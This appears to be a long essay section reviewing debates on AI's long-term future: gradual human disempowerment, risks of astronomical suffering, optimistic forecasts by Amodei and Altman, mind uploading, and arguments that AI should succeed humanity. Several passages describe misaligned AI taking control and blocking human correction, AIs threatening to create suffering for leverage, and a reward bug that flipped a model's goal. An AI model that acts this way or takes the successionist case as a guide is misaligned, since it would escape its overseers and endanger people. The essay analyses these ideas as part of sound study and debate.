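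People have often given that kind of feedback. The Luddites, who were English textile workers, broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Hollywood's writers have gone on strike for rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that AI now threatens skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise than the Luddites were. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose living depends on the technology, and the people it has displaced. He also doubts that the loss of control would be global, since Europe, China and the United States have such different institutions. His "social singularity" is the point at which people react so strongly to the prospect of superintelligence that they change its development before it arrives.

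*Gradual Disempowerment*, published more than a year earlier, contains the material for a good reply. When resistance worked in the past, it was usually because the powerful needed the people resisting. A strike hurts an owner who can't find other workers, and a revolution can succeed if soldiers refuse to shoot. The Luddites lost, but British workers later won the vote and legal unions while factories still depended on them. Once machines do the work, generate the taxes and staff the police, a government can ignore protesters without losing much. Slow change would become irreversible at that point, because people would have nothing left to withhold.

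People could lose control without anyone deciding that they should. *AI Safety as Control of Irreversibility* (2026) describes institutions sending more and more important decisions through whichever system is most efficient, until authority is concentrated in that system. Differences between countries might not do much to prevent this. Kulveit and colleagues point out that countries which give up some of AI's economic benefits to protect their citizens' influence could fall behind, leaving the strongest economies in places where people have the least say.

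The reply shows that resistance would probably fail if it came late, but not that people would wait so long. The wage model gives some reason to fear that they would. If pay rises during most of the transition, people will have the least reason to rebel when they have the most power to do so. Jedlička accepts that the gradual scenarios could unfold for a long time before unrest broke out, and that a government that crushed a revolt might permanently settle its society's course. He also concedes that people could lose control for good even while living peacefully with AI.

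Kulveit and colleagues want governments to track AI's share of GDP, the proportion of major company decisions that AIs make, and how complex laws have become. These figures would give people some idea of how much bargaining power they had left, but people would have to act on a forecast, before most of them had suffered any harm. The campaigners who sought a slowdown in 2026 asked governments to act that early, and the American accord that followed was voluntary.

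## The case that vast suffering would be worse than extinction

A small group of researchers worries less about machines taking control or killing people than about futures with vast numbers of beings whose lives are worse than no life at all. People who lost control to machines might still live comfortably, and people killed by machines would no longer suffer. Much of the group's work comes from the institute that Tomasik and others founded in 2013.

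Many people think that some conditions are worse than death. Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, cite a survey of seriously ill hospital patients, most of whom considered incontinence, life on a feeding tube and being unable to get out of bed worse than death. The patients were partly imagining these conditions, but some people do choose euthanasia over the life they have where it is legal. Sotala and Gloor apply the idea to whole civilisations. In his grid of risks, Bostrom treats extinction as the global equivalent of one person's death. His 2013 version also allows for a worse severity, "hellish", but lists no concrete outcomes under it. Sotala and Gloor add two, long torture followed by death for one person and a "global hellscape" for everyone.

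Bostrom rejected the rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. He argued that if the worst case is extinction, the rule implies that we should all party as if there were no tomorrow. Sotala and Gloor answer that vast suffering would be worse than extinction, so following the rule would mean trying to prevent that suffering instead.

### Why the numbers could be so large

DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* gives three premises for making the reduction of s-risks a priority. The first is that people can and should try to influence the very long-term future. The second is that preventing intense suffering is among the most important ways to improve that future. The third is that the best way to prevent it is to avoid the worst outcomes, rather than to make a typical future slightly better.

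The first premise depends on how many minds there may be. Bostrom once estimated that a single star could support 10²⁵ of them, mostly as software. If one in a trillion lived in torment, ten trillion minds would be suffering, more than eighty times the number of people ever born.

Technology has multiplied suffering before. People killed about 10 billion land animals a year for meat around 1970 and about 70 billion by 2020, many of them after miserable lives in factory farms. Hardly anyone wanted the animals to suffer, but factory farming made meat cheap.

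An s-risk need not outweigh everything good. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), which David Althaus and Lukas Gloor wrote when the centre was still called the Foundational Research Institute, imagines a future with 10³⁵ happy beings in which some event creates 10²⁵ unhappy ones. That would be an enormous amount of suffering, yet there would be ten billion happy beings for every unhappy one. Sotala and Gloor therefore grade the outcomes:

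- In an astronomical suffering outcome, a fraction of the population suffers more than everyone in Earth's history put together.
- In a net suffering outcome, more people at some point in time have mostly miserable lives than mostly happy ones.
- In a pan-generational net suffering outcome, the miserable lives outnumber the happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

Someone who gives happiness and suffering equal weight might accept an astronomical or net suffering outcome if it led to greater happiness later, but would always want to avoid a pan-generational one.

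Althaus and Gloor thought few people worked on s-risks partly because they are unpleasant to think about. Extinction threatens people's own families, while the victims of an s-risk may be distant, strange and hard to pity. They also expected a neglected field to offer some easy gains, and thought avoiding the worst futures might take less precision than achieving utopia. Both points are plausible, but people may also neglect a problem because they see no way to make progress on it.

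### Incidental, agential and natural s-risks

*A typology of s-risks* (Baumann, 2018) sorts risks of vast suffering by how the suffering comes about. Baumann calls his examples informed guesses, since a medieval scholar could hardly have foreseen the atomic bomb, and he suspects that risks nobody has yet imagined may account for most of the total risk.

Incidental s-risks are side effects. Suppose digital workers learn 5% faster when their mistakes hurt. A company that refuses to use pain has higher costs than its rivals. No manager wants the workers to suffer, but the painful design takes over the market, and because software is easy to copy, there are soon billions of these workers. Factory farming also causes suffering as a side effect, but Baumann doesn't count it as an s-risk, because an s-risk must exceed present suffering by several orders of magnitude.

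In agential s-risks, someone wants to cause harm. Sotala and Gloor imagine that the makers of the first superintelligence give every living person a planet or a galaxy, with no rules about what happens there. Most owners might be kind, but if one in a million of eight billion people were a determined sadist, 8,000 people could each create victims on their own territory, hurt them, heal them and start again.

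Natural s-risks would arise without anyone causing them. In a stable population, a fish that lays thousands of eggs leaves only about two offspring that live to breed. The rest die young from hunger, disease or predators. If sentient animals that reproduce this way evolved on many planets, these early deaths could continue for hundreds of millions of years with nobody there to help. Baumann worries less about these risks because people have found no sign of life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering. If people spread wildlife to other planets, he would call that an incidental s-risk.

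### How AI could cause suffering on this scale

AI makes this more serious because people can copy it easily and because it might pursue one goal for a very long time. A misaligned superintelligence would probably build many smaller agents to work for it. Pain evolved because it guides behaviour, so Sotala and Gloor think a superintelligence might build it into those workers if that were the most efficient way to guide them. They also draw on a psychological theory that negative emotions prompt specific responses, such as escape, while positive ones encourage play and exploration, which build skills and friendships. A superintelligence that needed only obedience from its workers might therefore give them fear but not joy. This is very speculative, since a good engineer might find a way to guide behaviour that involves no feeling.

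A superintelligence might also create simulated humans detailed enough to be conscious, put them through experiments to predict how people would behave, and then delete them. Bostrom calls this "mind crime". The AI might also simulate the evolution of whole planets, including the animals' suffering, to estimate how often intelligent life arises.

Some well-meant goals would not prevent this. An AI that cared only about humans could ignore suffering in its own software. One that aimed to maximize total happiness might even choose to cause suffering. Bostrom estimated that each second of delay in settling space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. An AI that took this literally might send out robots that suffer rather than spend a year designing ones that don't.

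#### Threats and conflict

Powerful AIs might also cause suffering as a bargaining tactic. Suppose one AI cares about suffering and another doesn't. The second can threaten to create a billion tortured minds unless the first hands over some resources. The first invites more threats if it always gives in, but if it refuses, the second may carry out the threat so that others believe its future threats. Neither AI wants the suffering for its own sake, and both would have preferred a deal.

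DiGiovanni notes that rational parties can fail to reach such a deal for the same reasons that human states go to war. They may disagree about what is fair, for instance. If one AI insists on 50 of 100 units of some resource because it considers equal shares fair, and another insists on 70 because it contributed more, their demands add up to 120 and they may fight.

One proposed safeguard is a "surrogate goal". Designers would train an AI to mind some harmless event, such as the destruction of a worthless token, as much as it minds real suffering. Anyone who wanted to threaten the AI could then threaten to destroy the token instead, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat. The difficulty is making the AI really care about the token, or at least convince others that it does.

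#### Rulers who want to punish

Psychologists have found that sadism tends to occur with psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others). The people who most enjoy cruelty may therefore be unusually keen to gain power and good at getting it. But a ruler needn't be a sadist to cause terrible suffering. Many ordinary people think wrongdoers deserve to suffer, even when the suffering would neither reform them nor deter anyone else. Today death ends any punishment, but a ruler with advanced technology might keep prisoners alive indefinitely, or copy their minds and punish the copies. Lock-in could prevent anyone from ever overthrowing the regime.

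Alignment would make this danger worse, because the ruler would have a perfectly obedient machine.

#### Designs that nearly succeed

An AI built to maximize paperclips would have no reason to cause suffering except where it helped make them. An AI whose values almost match human ones might be more dangerous, because it has learned exactly what matters to people. If its designers told it to maximize a measure of how good a future is by human standards, a single misplaced minus sign would make it pursue the worst future by that measure.

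OpenAI once made this mistake on a small scale. DiGiovanni recounts that its researchers were training a language model to avoid text that people rated badly, but a bug rewarded the model for that text instead, so it produced as much of it as it could. A bug this crude is easy to notice in a weak model, and developers would have many chances to catch it before building a superintelligence.

A subtler error in an AI's values would be harder to spot. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because they might cause "improper" dreams. An AI that learned its values from the historical record might give too much weight to ideas like this, or to the common belief that the guilty should suffer, while getting nearly everything else right.

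Yudkowsky has proposed keeping AI designs far away from errors that could reverse an AI's goal. If an AI never contains a full description of human values, reversing its goal wouldn't lead it to anything people consider worse than death. Leaving out that description would also mean giving up, at least at first, on an AI that builds the best possible future.

These near misses complicate the case for alignment research. Good alignment would prevent most incidental s-risks, but partial success could replace an AI that is indifferent to suffering with one whose values about it are nearly right, and a fully aligned AI could serve a cruel ruler. DiGiovanni concludes that alignment work is unlikely to reliably reduce s-risks. He has more confidence in research on how AIs can avoid destructive conflict.

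### Whether digital minds could suffer

Most of the largest estimates depend on software being able to suffer, and nobody knows whether it can. Functionalists think that a mind depends on what a system does, so a program that worked like a suffering brain would suffer too. Other philosophers and scientists think that consciousness requires a living body, or some physical property that ordinary computers lack. On their view, a program that simulates pain might not feel any, just as a simulated storm doesn't make anything wet.

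An AI's statements about itself are poor evidence of whether it can feel anything, because a chatbot trained on human writing would describe pain convincingly whether or not it felt any. Researchers have therefore looked at how the systems work. In 2023 a group led by the philosophers Patrick Butlin and Robert Long checked AI systems for features that leading scientific theories associate with consciousness. They found no strong candidate among the systems of that time, but no obvious technical barrier to building one. In 2025 Anthropic took the possibility seriously enough to let some of its models end persistently abusive conversations.

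Both the existence and the size of the risk depend on which kinds of programs can suffer. Sotala and Gloor point out that if very simple programs can suffer, an indifferent AI would probably create huge numbers of them by accident. If suffering requires something more elaborate, such as a particular kind of self-model, it would happen less often.

Doubt about whether software can feel is a good reason to lower the estimate of future suffering, but it weakens the optimists' case too. If software can't feel anything, space can't be filled with happy digital minds. Biological beings could still suffer, though in far smaller numbers.

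### The sum and its critics

Researchers who compare s-risks usually do so by expected suffering, which in its simplest form is

expected suffering = p × N × i × t

where p is the probability of the outcome, N is the number of minds that suffer, i is the average intensity on a scale from 0 to 1, and t is how many years each of them suffers.

Suppose, using invented figures, that a disaster is certain to happen and would leave eight billion people in moderate pain, at an intensity of 0.5, for ten years. The expected suffering is 1 × 8 billion × 0.5 × 10, or 40 billion units. Now take a future that has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening, but in which 10¹⁵ digital minds would suffer at an intensity of 0.8 for fifty years. Its expected suffering is 4 trillion units, a hundred times as much. With the 10²⁵ minds that Bostrom thought one star could support, a chance of 1 in 10¹⁶ would be enough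 to match the disaster.

Critics distrust such calculations because the result depends almost entirely on the most speculative numbers. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish a chance of 1 in 10¹⁶ from one of 1 in 10²⁰, yet choosing one over the other changes the answer ten thousandfold. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging. A stranger asks for your wallet and threatens to torture a trillion people by magic if you refuse. You don't believe him, but he can always name a number of victims large enough to outweigh your disbelief. A method that would make you hand over the wallet seems flawed.

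It is also hard to know which actions would help. DiGiovanni gives the example of campaigns to extend moral concern to more kinds of beings. These might protect those beings, or they might encourage future civilisations to create many more of them, some with miserable lives. Given this uncertainty, he suggests concentrating on events in the near future that could determine what happens for a very long time, above all the design of the first very powerful AIs. This means predicting much less far ahead, but people would still have to judge which designs are safer.

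Supporters also deny relying on tiny probabilities. Althaus and Gloor argue that even if each scenario is unlikely, the chance that at least one will happen may be fairly high, and the Center for Reducing Suffering agrees. Twenty scenarios with a 1% chance each would give about an 18% chance of at least one if they were independent, but many of them require both a civilisation that spreads through space and digital minds that can suffer. If all twenty needed such minds, and there were a 5% chance such minds were possible, the chance of at least one scenario could not exceed 5%.

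#### Few people want suffering

The strongest reason for optimism is that many people want the future to go well and hardly anyone wants it to go badly. Sotala and Gloor report two versions of this argument. Ben West, writing on the Effective Altruism Forum, says people are "not evil, just lazy". They buy meat from factory farms because it is cheap, and if meat grown from cells became cheaper, the farms would disappear. Carl Shulman argues that an advanced civilisation might devote some of its resources to producing as much pleasure as possible. Since few would want to do the same for pain, even a little benevolence could make happiness outweigh suffering.

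Laziness would protect the victims only if treating them kindly also took the least effort. Sotala and Gloor apply this to a world of uploads who do nothing but work. Robin Hanson expects such minds to be mostly happy, but Bostrom points out that anxious ones might be more productive. Shulman's argument is better, but it concerns the balance between happiness and suffering, and a mostly happy universe could still contain more suffering than there has ever been on Earth.

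Althaus and Gloor expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, if the two count equally. Their case for focusing on suffering therefore doesn't require a bleak forecast, and depends more on the moral weight of suffering.

### Why suffering might matter more than happiness

Most of these researchers think that preventing severe suffering is more urgent than creating happiness. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, thinks one unit of happiness makes up for one unit of suffering. Someone with a suffering-focused view might think it takes a hundred, at least for torture.

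Strict negative utilitarians hold that no amount of happiness can outweigh any suffering, because only the reduction of suffering counts. This view is much more extreme than requiring a hundred units of happiness to outweigh one of suffering. It implies that a world of billions of happy people is worse than an empty one if a single person in it has a headache. Someone who accepts the hundred-to-one ratio can call that world wonderful and still refuse to create it if doing so required enough torture.

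Another view, which philosophers call the Asymmetry, concerns only the creation of new lives. It holds that it is wrong to create someone who will have a miserable life, but that there is no duty to create someone who will have a happy one. Most people seem to believe something like this. They would blame a couple for knowingly having a child who would live only in agony, but not for choosing not to have children. On this view, it would be a catastrophe to create trillions of miserable lives, but no tragedy if trillions of possible happy ones never existed.

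The Asymmetry has proved very hard to turn into a consistent theory. If creating a happy life is neutral, then creating a fairly happy person and creating a very happy one should be equally good, which seems wrong. Some philosophers avoid this by saying that a new life is neutral only if it contains no suffering or frustration, and bad otherwise, which implies that nearly every birth makes the world worse.

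Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, argues from the ethics of exposing other people to danger rather than by ranking whole worlds. It seems right to drive a little too fast to get a badly injured person to hospital, even if this slightly endangers pedestrians, but wrong to endanger them just to make someone's pleasure more intense. Knutsson thinks that settling space to create happy lives resembles the second case. The people who might suffer can't consent, and they wouldn't be the ones who gain, because a terrible future and a wonderful one would contain different individuals.

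Knutsson concludes that people should generally try to prevent extinction only by methods that don't increase the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. Parents, too, expose a child to the risk of terrible suffering without its consent, though the child who bears that risk is also the one who may enjoy the life. Anyone who thinks it is fine to have children must accept that the chance of a good life can justify some risk of a dreadful one. Knutsson's argument then depends on how much risk is too much.

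### Whether the premise favours extinction

For a strict negative utilitarian, a painless end to humanity might be good if nothing worse came afterwards. For people with more moderate views, whether it would be good depends on what they expect the future to contain. Althaus and Gloor compare preventing extinction to buying lottery tickets, some of which lead to utopia and some to horrors. The more someone cares about suffering, the less attractive the tickets become.

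Even a strict negative utilitarian has little reason to welcome extinction by AI. An AI that killed everyone could then settle space and fill it with suffering workers and simulations, and no one would be left to object. Human extinction would also leave wild animals to suffer without help.

The main writers on s-risks reject any attempt to cause extinction or to obstruct people trying to prevent it. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, expected space settlement to increase total suffering but recommended making it go well rather than opposing other people's dreams of it. Althaus and Gloor give two reasons for this attitude. First, without cooperation, campaigners who want a large future and campaigners who fear one could spend all their money cancelling out each other's efforts, even though both would prefer a future without torture. Second, moral uncertainty means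 that someone who might be wrong about the importance of suffering should give other views some influence, much as a parliament gives seats to minorities.

Moral uncertainty also gives people who care more about happiness a reason to work on s-risks, since nearly every moral view condemns vast involuntary suffering. Some philosophers instead conclude from this uncertainty that humanity should first make sure it survives, so that it has time to work out what matters. DiGiovanni replies that survival doesn't guarantee that time. If groups of settlers spread out before people have reflected together, the distances between them may prevent later agreement, and an AI that has taken control won't let people change course.

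These replies show why a person who gives priority to suffering should cooperate with others, but not that she should regret a painless end to humanity. Knutsson, for example, would count the deaths of ten billion people as a huge number of personal disasters but sees no further loss in the disappearance of the species, a view many people will find hard to accept.

### Superintelligence as a cure

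A superintelligence with good values could also prevent suffering that people can't prevent alone. Competition might force companies or countries to use methods that all of them dislike, because whoever stopped first would lose. A powerful enough superintelligence could make everyone stop at once. It could forbid torture on every settled planet and relieve the suffering of wild animals without upsetting whole ecosystems. It might redesign minds to run on what David Pearce calls "gradients of bliss", so that a burned hand would feel less pleasant than usual rather than painful.

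To do all this, it would have to be so powerful that no one could resist it, so if its values were slightly wrong, no one could stop it from causing the suffering. Sotala and Gloor therefore want designers to prepare for failure, for example by giving an AI a modest fallback goal that takes over if its main goal fails certain checks. They think it may be much easier to build an AI that avoids creating a hell than one that creates the best possible world. The fallback goal couldn't simply be to reduce suffering, though, because rival AIs could then extort anything they wanted by threatening to cause it.

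Other measures don't depend on AI design. Knutsson considers conflict perhaps the most prominent risk factor, especially a war between great powers with advanced technology. He suggests helping the victims of wars of aggression in ways that also strengthen their defences. That would relieve suffering now and might discourage later attacks, so it would be worth doing even if no s-risk occurred.

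## The case for transcendence and for machine successors

People who are hopeful about superintelligence can want very different futures. Some want ordinary human lives without disease or poverty. Others want people to merge with machines or move their minds into computers. A few want AI to take humanity's place. Speeches about AI's promise often treat these hopes as one, even though curing cancer doesn't require anyone to become software and filling the galaxy with brilliant machines wouldn't help patients who have died.

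### Amodei's compressed century

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei asks what could happen in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he means something like a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". His main forecast is a "compressed 21st century", in which biology and medicine advance as far in those years as they otherwise would in 50 to 100. The expected results, as McCarty lists them in *Levers for Biological Progress*, include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

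Amodei imagines AI doing a biologist's whole job, including inventing methods, designing experiments, and directing robots or human assistants to carry them out. He thinks that more than half of progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, often a new tool for measuring or altering living things, such as CRISPR gene editing. He argues that more talent could make these discoveries at least ten times as frequent. His evidence is that the same few researchers keep making them, often in small projects, and that many came later than they could have. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

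Amodei concedes that several things would slow even a country of geniuses. Cells take days to grow, and experiments can take months on animals and decades on humans. Clean data are scarce, and living things are so complicated that it is hard to change one part and predict the result. Regulation adds delay. AI could get around some of these limits, for example by learning from cells what researchers now learn from live animals, but some delays would remain. He is therefore very sceptical that anyone could fit a century of progress into a year.

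A simple formula shows how much depends on the waiting. Suppose a fraction w of a century's research consists of waiting that nobody can shorten, and AI does everything else s times faster. The century's work then takes

100 × [w + (1 − w)/s] years.

If w is 5% and s is 100, the work takes about six years. If w is 20%, it takes about 21 years, and making the AI faster would hardly help. Amodei's ten years therefore require w, the share of unavoidable waiting, to be less than 10%. He thinks this is realistic because most discoveries don't depend on one another, so researchers could wait for many experiments at the same time.

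That seems plausible for new laboratory tools, but less so for slow diseases. Amodei says trials take so long mainly because most new drugs barely work, and only a huge study can detect a small benefit. The first COVID vaccines worked very well, and regulators approved them within nine months. But the virus was infecting so many people that the trials could quickly compare infections in the vaccine and placebo groups. Doctors couldn't test even a very effective drug for preventing Alzheimer's disease in healthy fifty-year-olds that quickly, unless they had an early sign that reliably predicted the disease.

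Ageing is the hardest case. PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Sees AI-Powered Advances Doubling Human Lifespans* reports that Amodei told the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that if people could double the human lifespan in a century without AI, they might do it in five to ten years with AI. Generations' *The End of Aging as We Know It* objects that even if someone already had a treatment that lengthened life by half, proving that it worked would take at least fifty years. So the most anyone could have within Amodei's ten years is an unproven treatment that scientists have good reason to trust. Amodei accepts that research on ageing needs a quicker way of testing drugs.

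In 2024 Amodei thought powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he said it could be only one or two years away, or considerably further. If it arrives in 2027, the century of progress he predicted should be complete between 2032 and 2037. AI had not cured any major disease by the end of 2026, but that doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast period starts only when powerful AI exists. People who disagree about whether a system is powerful enough will therefore also disagree about the deadline.

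Amodei is less confident outside medicine. Income per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and about $75,000 in the United States, and he says it would be a terrible moral failure if AI enriched only the United States. He also sees no strong reason to think AI naturally promotes democracy or peace.

### Altman's gentle singularity

Altman expects abundance to come from machines that help make more machines. In *The Gentle Singularity*, an essay of June 2025, he suggests that AI could speed up AI research until a decade's work takes a year, or even a month. Companies would build the first million humanoid robots in the usual way. Those robots could then dig the minerals, drive the trucks and run the factories that make more robots, chips and data centres. In the 2030s, people would still love their families and swim in lakes, but intelligence and energy would become so plentiful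 that, with good government, people could in theory have anything else.

He forecast that 2026 would probably bring systems that could work out new insights, and that 2027 might bring robots that could do tasks in the real world. The first forecast came true at least in mathematics, where AI systems had proved new results by the end of 2026. The second was not yet due, and it is so loosely worded that existing warehouse robots might satisfy it. Robots that could run a whole supply chain and build their own successors would be a much better test of his argument, but nobody had them.

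Zvi, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, accuses Altman of trying to convince people that everything will be fine when, by default, it clearly will not. Altman does say that people must first solve alignment and then keep superintelligence from becoming too concentrated in any one person, company or country. The pleasant lives he describes depend on both, but he says little about how to do either.

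### What people would do when nobody needs their work

Amodei finds it easier to predict cures than to say what people would live for if machines produced everything they need. He points out that most people aren't the best in the world at anything and don't seem to mind. He might spend a day trying to cycle faster up a mountain, even though someone else is much faster. He thinks meaning comes mostly from other people. Altman says a subsistence farmer from a thousand years ago would think many of us have fake jobs. He hopes the jobs of a thousand years from now will look just as fake to us, and is sure they will feel important to the people doing them.

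The farmer would be wrong about many modern jobs, though. A heart surgeon's patients may die if she stops working, but if machines could do everything better, nobody would be worse off without her work.

Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about this problem. He imagines a "solved world", in which technology is mature and politics has gone well, and distinguishes two kinds of redundancy. In shallow redundancy, people lose their jobs and fill their time with what they now do outside work. In deep redundancy, they also lose the reasons for many of those activities. People exercise partly to stay fit, but a pill might keep them fit. They study to know things, but a machine might put the knowledge straight into their brains. Robots might bring up children better than their parents could. Someone who wanted only to be happy could take a drug instead.

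Bostrom still thinks such a world could be very good. People could enjoy pleasure, beauty and activities they value for their own sake. They could also adopt artificial purposes, as golfers do. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole by hitting it with a club, so a machine that drops it in is no help to her. Other purposes come from ties between people. If a friend wants you at her wedding, a robot can't go in your place.

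The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy is more worried, and uses the term "ikigai risk", from a Japanese word for what makes life worth living, for the danger that people will be safe and comfortable but have no purpose. Grey and Segerie say this could happen if AI became better than people at every activity that gives life meaning, including art and research. People might reserve some activities for humans or find new purposes in working with AI, but Grey and Segerie ask whether meaning that people preserve artificially can satisfy them.

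Chess gives some reason to think people can still value an activity after machines surpass them at it. Computers have beaten the world's best players since 1997, and millions of people still play, study and watch the game. But chess is a game, whereas a medical researcher wants to cure a disease, and a pretend search for a cure would not interest her. If AI finds the cure first, she loses something that mattered to her. But nobody would keep the disease going for her sake, so her loss is a poor reason to reject abundance.

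### Merging with machines and uploading minds

People in a solved world could also alter their own brains so that they never felt bored or useless. That would take them from the first hope to the second, which is to change human beings themselves. Altman also thinks that fast connections between brains and computers might arrive by about 2035, and that some people will "plug in" while many others live much as before.

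Kurzweil's vision centers on people merging with machines. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he predicts that in the 2030s tiny robots in the blood vessels of the brain will link it to computers elsewhere. The computers would keep improving while the brain stayed much the same, so more of a person's thinking would happen outside the skull over time. He also kept his earlier dates of 2029 for a computer that can pass as human in conversation and 2045 for the singularity.

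Kurzweil's first forecast date looked reasonable at the end of 2026. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, of the University of California, San Diego, asked judges to chat for five minutes with a person and a machine and pick out the person. When they told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to act as a particular kind of human, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. Kurzweil's bet on this forecast requires two-hour interviews, which are much harder to pass. The merger of people and machines was much further off. Existing implants let a few paralysed patients move a cursor or speak through a computer, but they pick up signals from a tiny fraction of the brain's 86 billion neurons.

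Uploading would run a mind on a computer instead of a brain. In the usual proposal, scientists preserve a brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph them. Software then traces every neuron and connection and estimates how strong each connection is, and a computer runs the resulting model. In 2024 a team published a full map of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 139,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many, and the fly map leaves out much of the chemistry that a working copy would need. Amodei thinks uploading is almost certainly possible in principle but probably won't happen within the five to ten years his forecast covers.

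### Whether an upload would be the same person

Suppose surgeons scan the brain of a woman called Anna and destroy it in the process. They then start a program that remembers her childhood, loves her husband and laughs at the same jokes. On a psychological theory of personal identity, which goes back to John Locke, people survive as long as their memories, intentions and character continue in the right way. Anna has therefore survived and now lives in a computer. On a biological theory, which the philosopher Eric Olson defends, a person is a living human animal. That animal died in the scanner, so Anna is dead, and the program is someone new who remembers her life.

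Asking the program won't settle the matter. It has Anna's memories, so it will say that it is Anna whichever theory is right.

The psychological theory faces a problem if the scanner leaves Anna's brain unharmed, so that she gets up from the table just as the program starts. Both the woman and the program remember lying down, so the theory implies that both are Anna, and therefore that they are the same person. But they can't be, because the woman can die tomorrow while the program keeps running. A defender of the theory could reply that a person survives only if there is exactly one continuation. Then whether Anna lives on in the computer would depend on whether the surgeons destroy her body, even though this makes no difference to the program.

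In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit concluded from cases like this that what matters in survival is that someone's mental life continues from yours, rather than identity. This holds even if there are two such people and neither is strictly you. On his view, Anna has about as much reason to welcome the upload as to welcome waking up tomorrow. Someone who accepts the biological theory could agree that the program is a good thing to leave behind, but would think of it more as a child or a memoir than as Anna's survival.

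Some people hope that a gradual change would avoid the problem. Surgeons might replace 1% of Anna's neurons with electronic parts every month while she stayed awake and noticed nothing. After 100 months no living neuron would be left, yet it would be hard to name the month she died. This makes survival seem more likely but doesn't prove it, since many real changes, such as a child becoming an adult, have no sharp boundary. Anyone who thinks the slow method preserves Anna and the fast one kills her also has to explain why speed matters so much when both could end with the same machine.

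Whether to upload may depend on what a person has to lose. A patient with a week to live could reasonably accept an upload even if she thought it had only a 10% chance of saving her, but a healthy thirty-year-old would be risking fifty years of life on a disputed theory of personal identity. Both would also be betting that software can be conscious, because if it can't, neither would survive in the computer, whichever theory is right.

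### The argument for letting AI replace people

*In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, a 2017 paper by the philosopher Derek Shiller, proposes that humanity should die out and leave its resources to artificial creatures with better lives. Shiller argues that improving human beings is a harder way to make the world better, because our bodies did not evolve to be easy to repair and they need a lot of food and space.

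Shiller assumes that people will be able to create artificial minds like ours in every way that matters morally, including consciousness, but without faults such as cruelty and ageing. Most people agree that it would be wrong to wreck the climate for our own benefit, even if the victims would never have existed without that choice. Shiller thinks we have similar reason to make future generations much better off when this takes comparatively little sacrifice from us, even if it changes who they are. He argues that artificial people could have far better lives than biological ones using the same land and energy, so we should choose them as our descendants once we can make them.

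Shiller rules out force and suicide. Instead, each generation could have fewer children, and the last humans would have their artificial descendants for company. He leaves open whether it would be wrong for humanity to continue, and says only that replacing ourselves would be "the good and decent thing". He answers people who value human variety by saying that artificial creatures could be more varied than we are, and that a few small human communities could remain.

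Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, thinks something like this will happen whether or not people choose it. He gave his reasons in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel:

1. No government or organisation speaks for all of humanity, and people don't agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
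3. They won't stop at the human level.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Control would then pass to AI or to people whom AI has enhanced. The fourth step is the weakest, because power among humans depends on much besides intelligence, and the cleverest people seldom rule. But it is more plausible for machines that are far more intelligent than any human and can copy themselves.

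Sutton recognises that none of this would make succession good, but he encourages people to welcome it anyway. Animals and people reproduce without understanding how their own minds work, whereas AIs could design their successors deliberately. Sutton considers this change one of the great stages in the history of the universe, after the formation of stars, planets and life. He also thinks we can choose to see the machines as our offspring.

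NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* reports his view that superintelligent agents will take several decades, so events up to the end of 2026 can't show whether he is right. Moravec's forecast that personal computers would match the brain by about 2030 came true early in one narrow sense. He estimated the brain's power at ten trillion calculations a second, and graphics cards for home computers passed that figure before 2020. Nobody could run a human mind on one, so either his estimate was too low or calculating speed was never the main obstacle.

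It is unclear how many people share these hopes. *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, a Vox article, describes an invitation-only symposium on creating a "Worthy Successor", which the market researcher Dan Faggella held in New York in September 2025. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* calls such thinking fairly widespread in Silicon Valley, but the journalist Jasmine Sun, in conversations with AI researchers that Qureshi summarises, found only a few who hoped that machines would run the world. Neither source gives a count. Jan Kulveit, the first author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that such ideas could spread because they relieve the distress of thinking about AI's dangers. This may explain their appeal, but it doesn't show that they are false.

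Someone can also want artificial descendants without wanting people to disappear. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher argues that such descendants could make our lives more meaningful, partly because humanlike lives would continue after we die. Raising them might also give people a purpose in Bostrom's solved world.

### A catastrophe of replacement

Successionists point out that an AI that replaced humanity might build a civilisation with its own science, friendships and happiness. The end of humanity would still be a catastrophe, but it would not leave the universe with nobody to enjoy it, which is what people who fear extinction often picture.

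This makes a great difference on an impersonal view. If the future with people were worth 100, an empty universe 0 and the AI civilisation 80, replacement would lose 20 units, while an empty universe would lose all 100. The deaths of eight billion people would barely affect the total, because the future could contain so many more lives.

Adding up welfare in this way can also favour worse lives. *Eigenism* (2026) gives the example of a hundred trillion AIs whose lives are barely worth living. If each of ten billion humans has a welfare of 80, their total is 800 billion. If each AI has a welfare of only 0.01, their total is a trillion, so the sum favours replacing us. *Eigenism* avoids this by giving welfare moral weight only when it is connected to a community, so that mass-produced minds add little. But that rule has a serious drawback, since it seems to make a lonely hermit's pain matter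 less than a popular person's.

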